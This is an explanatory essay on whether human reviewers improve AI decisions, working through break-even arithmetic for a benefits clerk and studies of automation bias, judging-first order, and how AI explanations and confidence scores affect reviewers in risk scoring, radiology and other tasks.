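| AI's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
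| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.00% | 0.95% | 2.95% |
| 2% | 0.80% | 0.98% | 1.78% |
| 1.64% | 0.66% | 0.98% | 1.64% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.99% | 1.39% |

The clerk works equally well in every row, but she reduces errors when the model is wrong 2% of the time and increases them when it is wrong 1% of the time. If an office buys a more accurate model, a review that used to reduce errors could therefore start adding them, even if nobody changes how they work.

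Making the clerk more vigilant would have limited value. Even if she caught every error, her break-even point would only fall to 0.99%. Halving her false override rate would lower it further, to 0.83%, even if her catch rate stayed the same. These figures assume that she corrects every error she catches. If she corrects only 80% of them, her break-even point rises to about 2.04%, and her review does slight harm even at an AI error rate of 2%.

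The AI's error rate also varies between letters, so an office can send out fewer wrong letters by choosing which ones the clerk reviews. Suppose the model writes 10,000 letters and gets 100 wrong, including 70 of the 1,000 about irregular income. If the clerk reviews everything, 139 wrong letters go out. If she reviews only the 1,000 about irregular income, she catches 42 errors and spoils about nine correct letters, so about 67 wrong letters go out.

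Review can also be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors, provided the errors it removes are much worse than the ones it adds. Suppose the model's 100 errors are all wrongful refusals that do £3,000 of harm each, while the clerk's mistakes are small errors in the amount that do £300 each. Without review, the harm comes to £300,000. If she reviews all 10,000 letters, she leaves 40 wrongful refusals and adds 99 wrong amounts. The number of errors rises from 100 to 139, but the harm falls by half, to £149,700.

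This justification fails if the clerk's own mistakes are also wrongful refusals, in which case the harm rises to £417,000. It also depends on her catching the severe errors. She could catch 60% of all errors by fixing misspelt names and still miss most of the wrongful refusals.

### Better than the AI, or better than the person?

The break-even condition compares reviewed decisions with what the AI would have produced alone. Comparing them with what staff would have produced alone can give the opposite answer. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was higher than the AI's unedited summaries (4.7) but lower than summaries people wrote themselves (5.8).

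The first test matters to an office that already runs a model and is considering adding a clerk, and the second to one that already has clerks and is considering buying a model. An office that can choose freely should compare the combination with whichever of the two is better alone, since it could use that one by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that makes all three comparisons. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Each effect size comes from one comparison and is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value means the combination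 did worse.

| People and AI together, compared with | All 370 effect sizes | AI stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 (not significant) | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(Two cells in the same column can describe the same comparison and still differ slightly, because each row comes from a separate statistical model.)

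On average, AI helped people, but the combination was worse than the better of the two alone. The results are more useful for review when split by who was stronger. When the AI was stronger, adding a person made its decisions moderately worse. When people were stronger, adding a person improved on the AI enormously, partly because people were already much better than the AI before they saw its answer. In these cases the combination also beat people working alone, which is more impressive.

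Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
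| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. Participants reduced that to 10% on the birds, so they must have fixed at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, and they spoiled at least 5% of the AI's right answers. The AI's 27% error rate is far above the 1.64% at which the benefits clerk breaks even, so a reviewer can do harm even when the AI makes many errors.

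This fits Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do. But someone who spots fake reviews with 55% accuracy is doing only slightly better than guessing, and can't look up the answer the way a clerk with this year's rent table can.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose between options or gave a number, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it did slightly better (0.19). That gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and wasn't statistically significant, though the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because creative work often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that the AI can fill in. A benefits letter involves both deciding the claim and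 writing the explanation, and these results give more reason to worry about the decision than about the wording.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI assumes that the office knows which is better, and often it won't, especially with a new model. The combination beat the worse of the two by a large margin (1.14), so an office that can't yet tell can reasonably have a person and an AI work together to avoid relying on the worse one. This becomes less attractive once the office has measured how accurate each one is.

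In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore apply most directly to an officer with an AI adviser, and less directly to a clerk who approves finished letters or a supervisor who watches a dashboard. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in radiology or bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful, keeping a person who prevents some of them may be right even if the AI is more accurate on average.

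### Whether newer AI changes the result

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly predate generative AI. Just over half of the effect sizes, 198, involved deep-learning models, another 65 involved a simulated AI, and the rest came from simpler models. The average loss was concentrated in the simpler models (−0.59), while deep-learning combinations performed almost the same as the better of the human or AI alone (−0.02). Results also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. From these figures, a reader could reasonably have expected the loss to disappear as AI improved.

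In an October 2026 preprint, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated an earlier meta-analysis for generative AI only, using almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but still worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced that loss to −0.20.

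The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes (about 9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. An office therefore can't tell from most research on generative AI whether a reviewer improves on its model, even if the reviewer performs well with the model's help. The few experiments that did test the AI alone may also differ systematically from the others. Both averages also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, so neither measures only how many errors remain.

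AI agents did most of the update, from finding the papers to extracting their results. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent built on a different family of models agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions about which papers to include. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families can still make similar errors. But the update agrees with their earlier result, which people compiled, so its main pattern is less likely to come from a mistake in the automated process.

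### Risk scores and the people who use them

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied what people do with an accurate prediction. They recruited 554 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, drawn from a set of 500, and rated each one's risk from 0% to 100%. Roughly half also saw the predictions of a model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the risk-scoring tools in American courts.

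Participants earned more for more accurate predictions. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. If a defendant kept to the terms, a prediction of 0% earned 1, 50% earned 0.75 and 100% earned nothing.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
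| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants predicted to break the terms of their release, among those who kept to them. On both measures, people who saw the score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score earned more than its predictions would have earned. In a follow-up question, ten participants said they had followed the score completely, and they averaged 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the nine who said they had ignored it. These groups are tiny and chose their own strategies, but their results give no sign that people knew when to depart from the score. Participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to do slightly worse.

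Participants also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided predictions, its upward influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of cases with a Black defendant and 22% of cases with a white one. Green and Chen found that much of this difference came from facts such as prior convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The model had already accounted for those convictions, so participants who raised the risk because of them were counting them twice. Gaube and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias.

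In a larger experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried to improve the arrangement. They tested 1,156 people on pretrial release and 732 on whether borrowers would default on loans. Some participants saw only the case, some also saw the score, and others saw the score with an added feature, such as an explanation or an answer already filled in to match it. Participants were more accurate with the score than without it in every version except the one that showed them the true outcome after each case. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction before seeing the score. But in every version, they failed to judge how accurate they or the score were, and they didn't rely on the score more when it was performing better.

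Across all the pretrial conditions, participants' average score was 0.768 and the model's was 0.803. It was hard for a reviewer to add accuracy on this task. Of the 300 defendants in the sample, 32.3% broke the terms of their release, so someone who ignored every profile and predicted a 30% chance each time would have scored about 0.781, more than the average participant.

The participants in the pretrial experiments were laypeople, and a judge might do better. The 2024 meta-analysis gives only modest support for this, since the average shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. A more important limitation is that the participants had almost no information that the model lacked. They saw the five facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender, whereas a judge can also question the defendant and hear from a lawyer.

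### What each view can take from this

The missing information matters most for the view that a person should review every consequential decision. The pretrial experiments didn't test its argument about context, so they can't refute it. But supporters can't claim that decisions are generally more accurate just because a human made them, and where the AI is stronger, the evidence suggests the opposite. They can still argue that the person affected is owed a human hearing, or that review prevents a few very severe errors. The second argument needs data on which errors reviewers catch.

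Critics who think review gives false assurance can fairly cite the −0.53 result. An official who defends an accurate system by promising that a person always has the final say may be describing a step that makes it less accurate. But the results don't show that people are incapable of checking AI, because participants fixed most of its mistakes on the bird photographs. None of these experiments measured whether a reviewer's presence reassures the public, which is half of the critics' argument.

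In the 2024 meta-analysis, which compared human-AI combinations with the better of the two working alone, about 98% of the variation in results reflected something other than sampling error. A poor average therefore doesn't mean that every arrangement performs poorly, which is encouraging for those who think review works when an organisation designs it well. But two of the clearest influences were the type of task and whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. An office settles both when it decides what to automate and whom to employ, before anyone designs the review interface. A good clerk and a good model also won't necessarily do better together than either would alone.

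An experiment by Hemmer and colleagues offers promising support for the view that people should review fewer items. An AI model classified an image itself when its confidence exceeded its estimate of a person's accuracy on that image, and sent the person the rest. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another experiment, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on specific features of a patient, and the AI then produced the assessment. Together they scored 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.

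These two experiments and the one on summaries were the only ones in the 2024 meta-analysis that divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is an association and may reflect other features of those experiments. The MASAI mammography trial is much larger, but it had no group in which the software decided alone, so its results can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds.

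## Do reviewers catch the AI's errors, and does judging first help?

In laboratory experiments, reviewers have missed about a third to four-fifths of an automated system's wrong answers. A common proposal for reducing these misses is human-first order, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. The evidence is mixed. Participants in Green and Chen's larger experiment on risk scores were most accurate when they judged first, but judging first apparently didn't help physicians in a November 2026 experiment on heart sounds.

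### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. A commission error means following a wrong prompt from the system without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Suppose the benefits office's software highlights doubtful figures in each draft letter. If it highlights a correct rent figure and the clerk changes it, she has made a commission error. If it leaves a wrong figure unmarked and she doesn't look at it, she has made an omission error. Omission errors are harder to prevent. When a figure is highlighted, she only has to check that figure, but to find an unmarked error she has to search the whole letter, which is the work the highlighting was supposed to save her.

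Commission errors can also happen in two ways. The clerk may never open the rent table, or she may open it, see that it doesn't match the software's answer, and trust the software anyway. Putting the table beside the letter would help in the first case but not in the second.

People may also check less when a system is usually right, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links it to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A clerk who answers the phone while she approves drafts is therefore at more risk of complacency than one who only reviews. Checking less is partly sensible, because a careful check is less likely to find an error when the model is more accurate. But it means that reviews can become less careful when an office switches to a better model.

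### Automation bias in a flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty people used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

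The task imitated a cockpit, but the participants were undergraduates earning course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) also describes them as student volunteers.

Over eight simulated flights there were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
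| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had to watch for everything missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed no wrong instructions.

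The students with the aid still did better overall than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. So a high rate of automation bias doesn't by itself show that people would do better without the system.

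On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Telling a clerk that her software makes mistakes may therefore achieve little, since these students already believed their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

### A second person, a reminder and a warning

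In another experiment, Skitka's team tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The team also gave each student one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| Told that they could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check them | 3.31 |
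| Told to check them, and taught about commission and omission errors | 2.59 |

Only the training about the errors made a statistically significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training, but had no detectable effect on omission errors. This gives some support to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A warned clerk may be more sceptical of a suspicious recommendation, but these results give no reason to expect her to find more of the mistakes her software didn't flag.

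*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical studies, also describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

The "Verify" label had no detectable effect, and neither did adding a second person. The second result is surprising because participants missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If two people each missed that share independently, only about 10% of the events would be missed by both. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and each person could assume the other was watching. The EU Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires each person to verify the match separately, which these pairs didn't do. Skitka also mentions a companion study in which automation bias persisted in two-pilot crews.

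### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

The students had no expertise to help them reject a wrong instruction. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard system for classifying breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

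The last column below is calculated from the other two, weighted by the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. Those counts come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
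| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the five very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The other two groups' decisions were less accurate than the suggestions they were reviewing.

All three groups of radiologists also gave the wrong category in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply accepting everything. They seem to have made mistakes at least partly because they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Telling them to be more sceptical in general would not necessarily fix that, and might lead them to reject more of the correct suggestions.

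RSNA's release also reports that average reading times fell during the experiment. Complacency could explain this, but the radiologists may also have become quicker with practice.

Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. If those 12 were difficult, some of the drop in accuracy wasn't caused by automation bias. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, allows a comparison because nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. The figures below cover the readings in which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

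| Readers | Rated the scan unremarkable without AI | Rated it unremarkable with the false mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Here the AI's mark changed the inexperienced readers' minds, since the same people had more often cleared the same scans without it. But each group made only 30 readings, so chance could explain why the very experienced readers seemed unaffected. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier mammography research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of wrong advice.

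Experience may help mainly because experienced readers are more likely to know the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases. The accuracy of advanced residents, who had finished a rotation in breast imaging, stayed about the same. But early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI's output was correct, so some of their errors probably reflected a lack of skill.

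Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures don't address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, then wrong suggestions for 30% of the main set, a pattern few clinics would resemble.

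### How judging first should work

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number or answer one sees and adjust too little. Suppose an officer has to decide how many hours of home help a claimant needs each week. Based on the file alone, she would estimate about 20, but the AI recommends 10. If she sees the recommendation first, she may start from 10 and adjust to 14. If she writes down 20 before seeing it, she may compromise at 17.

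| | Decision | Error if 20 is right | Error if 10 is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-first | 14 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Human-first | 17 hours | 3 hours | 7 hours |

In this example, judging first moves the decision closer to the officer's own view, which helps if she is right and hurts if the AI is right. Judging first doesn't remove anchoring, because her first answer can also become an anchor.

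*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who reject accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Sánchez gives a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning as an example of how much this resistance might lower performance. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores don't show why physicians with access used so little of the model's advantage, but asking them to commit to an answer first could have made it harder for them to change their minds.

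Judging first can also change where people look. If a radiologist reads the whole image before the AI's marks appear, she has at least looked at the areas the AI leaves unmarked. This may reduce omission errors more than a warning does. The MASAI trial delayed the marks in this way but didn't test the effect of the order separately.

Sánchez proposes a similar habit for clinicians, who would form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and investigate any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a framework whose effects nobody has measured.

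An office that is considering the change needs to know its effect on correct drafts as well as wrong ones. Suppose human-first order increases the catch rate by Δc and the false override rate by Δf. If e is the AI's error rate, and the clerk properly corrects every error she catches, the new order reduces errors only if

e > Δf / (Δc + Δf)

For example, if judging first raises the clerk's catch rate from 40% to 60% but also raises her false override rate from 1% to 3%, it would reduce the number of wrong letters only if the AI is wrong more than 9.1% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, judging first would increase the share of wrong letters from 3.95% to 4.85%.

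Judging first also takes time, so the office could require it only for refusals and a sample of awards. If the clerk has to enter the amount she expects, the office would have to discourage her from typing an arbitrary number just to unlock the draft. Locking the first entry and occasionally comparing it with the file would help.

### The heart-sound experiment

The experiment with physicians appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises its design and results. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, and lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

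The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. The first figure is lower than the AI's initial reliability, so the physicians would apparently have done better at the start by accepting every AI answer. The second is more encouraging than it seems. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy there was also the share of AI errors they caught. That share is much higher than the inexperienced radiologists' in Dratsch's experiment, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

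Far fewer of them realised that the system had failed. Only six of the 48 volunteered that it had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. A physician can apparently reject several wrong answers, treat each as an isolated mistake, and never conclude that the system is broken. Neely reports that the researchers recommend that the organisation monitor the system, much as the safety team does in Gaube and colleagues' hospital example.

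One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Judging first didn't improve their performance. In the last block, they got 52% right, while the physicians who saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

That is strange if anchoring on the AI was the main problem, because judging first should have helped most when every suggestion was wrong. But the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm, because the study tested only 48 physicians, 38% of them still in training, on one laboratory task. According to Neely, the researchers call the findings initial evidence.

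### Why the results may differ

Green and Chen's participants gave a percentage, while the physicians had to classify a sound. This may matter because percentages can be averaged. If a person first puts a defendant's risk at 50% and the risk score is 30%, she can settle on 40%, and averaging two imperfect estimates often reduces the error. A physician can't average the two when the AI's classification differs from hers. She has to decide which is right, and a weak first judgment may not help her do that.

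A first judgment can only protect what the reviewer already knows, so her skill without the AI also limits how much judging first can help. Suppose she would correctly judge 90% of the cases the AI gets wrong if she worked alone, and keeps 80% of those correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. Her first judgments would then lead her to catch 72% of the AI's errors. If she would get only half of those cases right alone and kept the same share of her correct answers, she would catch 40%. She may also catch a few more errors when the disagreement makes her look again.

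The mismatched cues in the heart-sound experiment may have weakened the physicians' first judgments. A physician who trusted the misleading cue would have written down a wrong answer before seeing the AI's. If the AI then gave the same wrong answer, she would have had two apparently separate reasons to believe it. This could explain the poor result in the last block, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

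Feedback may also matter, because a physician who disagrees with the AI and never finds out which of them was right can't easily learn whether to trust it less. But feedback doesn't reliably solve this, since Green and Chen's participants got no benefit from the score when they also saw the true outcomes.

A record of first judgments could help even when the right answers are unknown. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents read images unaided and then reassessed them with the AI's output. This let the researchers count how often the residents changed their minds and see whether they moved towards the experts' answer.

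An office could use the same kind of record to watch for a failing model. If a case has two possible answers, and the reviewer and the AI make their mistakes independently, they will disagree at a rate of

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a

where p is the reviewer's accuracy without the AI and a is the AI's accuracy. The table applies this to the four levels of reliability in the heart-sound experiment, with made-up reviewers.

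| AI's accuracy | Disagreements if the reviewer is 80% accurate | Disagreements if she is 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 26% | 42% |
| 60% | 44% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 80% | 60% |

With the better reviewer, disagreements rise from about a quarter of cases to four-fifths, which would be hard to miss if software kept count. The rate is almost the same across the first three steps with the weaker reviewer. A physician busy classifying the next sound probably isn't keeping count, which may be why writing down her own answer didn't help her notice the failure. In this case, human-first order would help whoever reads the log.

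Neely lists the abrupt failure as a limit of the study, since most systems don't fall from 50% to 0% at once. It's unclear which way this affects the results. A sudden collapse should be easier to notice than a slow decline, so reviewers in a real clinic might do even worse. But a slow decline would give reviewers and anyone monitoring the log more time to change how they use the system.

### Deciding before the results are visible

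A reviewer can also commit to a decision before seeing the results that follow from it. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow of this kind, in which AI agents carried out social-science studies from the research question to the draft paper. A person had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish, and the workflow asked for each approval before showing the later results.

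This workflow uses sequence differently from the heart-sound experiment, because the person still reviews what the AI proposes. It is meant to keep her from judging the method by its result, since a researcher who already knows that a weak method produced a striking finding may be tempted to defend the method. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be to decide which documents a claim needs before learning whether the model recommends refusal.

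Zhu and colleagues compared this workflow with one in which the same language model ran every stage without human approval. Each workflow completed 100 runs in the main experiment, and three experts assessed the results.

| Share of runs | With human approval | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The available data could answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The method could credibly establish cause and effect | 65% | 31% |
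| The written results matched the analysis | 78% | 29% |
| At least one critical failure | 16% | 72% |

Human approval wasn't the only change that accompanied the large fall from 72% to 16%. In the first workflow, fixed, reproducible code prepared the data and ran the statistics, while in the second the language model wrote the code for these steps. Another 80 runs suggested that the fixed code and the human approvals each helped independently. The 16% figure also seems to use a fairly narrow definition of failure, because 35% of the runs with human approval still lacked a credible method.

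The experiment also doesn't show that the timing of the decisions made the reviewers more careful. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the reviewers spent, what they paid attention to or whether different reviewers would have disagreed. The approvals may have worked simply because reviewers could stop a bad study, regardless of what they had seen. To test the timing, researchers would need to keep the same approvals and fixed code, and let some reviewers see the results before judging the method.

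## How the AI's wording, confidence and explanations affect reviewers

In the automation-bias experiments, reviewers mostly saw a short answer, such as a category or an instruction. A language model can give a reviewer several paragraphs explaining its answer. Naito points out that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and these models write fluently whether or not they are accurate. A clerk who doesn't understand a case will often write something vague or muddled, so her supervisor knows to look closely, but a model that has misread the same case may well produce a clear, well-organised letter.

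### A summary that supports itself

Suppose an officer has to decide how much home help a claimant needs. His file runs to 60 pages, and the office's system condenses it to this:

> Mr Hale is 78 and lives alone. He had a hip operation in February and has recovered well. He can wash and dress himself, and his daughter brings him meals every day. Ten hours of help a week would meet his needs.

If the officer reads only the summary, she will probably find nothing wrong with it. A man who has recovered from his operation can plausibly dress himself, and if he can do that and his daughter provides his meals, he doesn't need much help. The officer may get a different impression if she opens the file.

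| Claim in the summary | What the file contains |
| --- | --- |
| He is 78 and lives alone | His application form confirms both |
| He has recovered well | His surgeon wrote in April that the hip had healed |
| He can wash and dress himself | A nurse noted that he was dressed when she visited, but nobody recorded who had dressed him |
| His daughter brings him meals every day | She does, but she wrote to the office that she is moving abroad next month |

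The claim about washing and dressing has no real support. If the officer asks the system to justify it, it can answer that a nurse found Mr Hale dressed and that his hip has healed. The same model that made the mistake also selects the facts in this answer, so the answer is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The sentence about the daughter is true but misleading, because the summary leaves out her letter. Naito cites a study of clinical summaries in which language models invented something in 1.47% of cases and left something out in 3.45%. Omissions are also harder to find, because the officer can look up a claim she doubts, but nothing in the summary prompts her to look for a letter it never mentions.

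### Explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a bad explanation helps people notice a bad answer. Some of the 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. In earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations, the AI alone had done better than the person and the AI together.

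Every participant with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words or sentences. No AI method could write decent explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher argued for each wrong choice in the same tone as for the right one. This part of the experiment is the closest to generated text, because a wrong answer came with a readable argument for it.

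People with AI help were more accurate than either the AI alone or unaided people on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not detectably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining its answer. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

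These two effects can cancel out. If an AI is right 84% of the time, and an explanation makes people accept 2% more of its right answers and 10% more of its wrong ones, overall accuracy barely changes (0.84 × 2 ≈ 0.16 × 10). With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same explanation would raise overall accuracy by almost two points. An office that measured only accuracy would call this an improvement, even though its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

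The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what improved their accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert-written explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

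### When an answer is cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a more hopeful account, in which explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its best example is maze solving. Finding a route through a large maze takes a long time, but a person can quickly check whether a route drawn by an AI crosses a wall. In such tasks, people and AI together can do better than either alone. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's answer doesn't usually allow this kind of check, because a reader can agree that the words are relevant without knowing whether the answer is right.

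This distinction explains Bansal's results fairly well, and it also suggests that the officer needs to see each claim beside the passage it came from. If the system's summary contains 12 claims and she takes two minutes to find the basis for each one in the file, checking them all takes 24 minutes. With the passages alongside, she might need 15 seconds for each claim, or three minutes in total, and far more officers will do a check that short.

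However, a summary that makes twelve accurate claims about Mr Hale doesn't prove that ten hours of help is enough, because the daughter's letter may not be among the passages on the screen. A maze is different, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the maze has a solution.

### What an expression of doubt can do

A system can also show the reviewer its confidence, as a number or a phrase such as "I'm not certain". This is useful only if the stated confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence and got the same result for beer and book reviews.

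| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More confident half | 24 | 1 |
| Less confident half | 18 | 7 |

Low confidence was therefore a good sign of where to look, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half. But the other 18 answers in that half were right, so someone who reversed all 25 would have made more mistakes than they fixed. To benefit from the warning, people had to judge the doubtful reviews correctly themselves. They also had no warning about the eighth mistake, which was in the more confident half.

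Bansal and colleagues tested a system that highlighted the best evidence for the AI's answer and, when the AI's confidence was low, for the opposite answer too. Participants then agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as the researchers intended. On the beer reviews, this seemed to help when the AI was wrong, compared with always explaining only the AI's preferred answer. When the AI was right, it seemed to do better than always showing both sides, which suggests that constant counter-arguments make people give up some correct answers. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Everyone who had AI help also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the confidence score.

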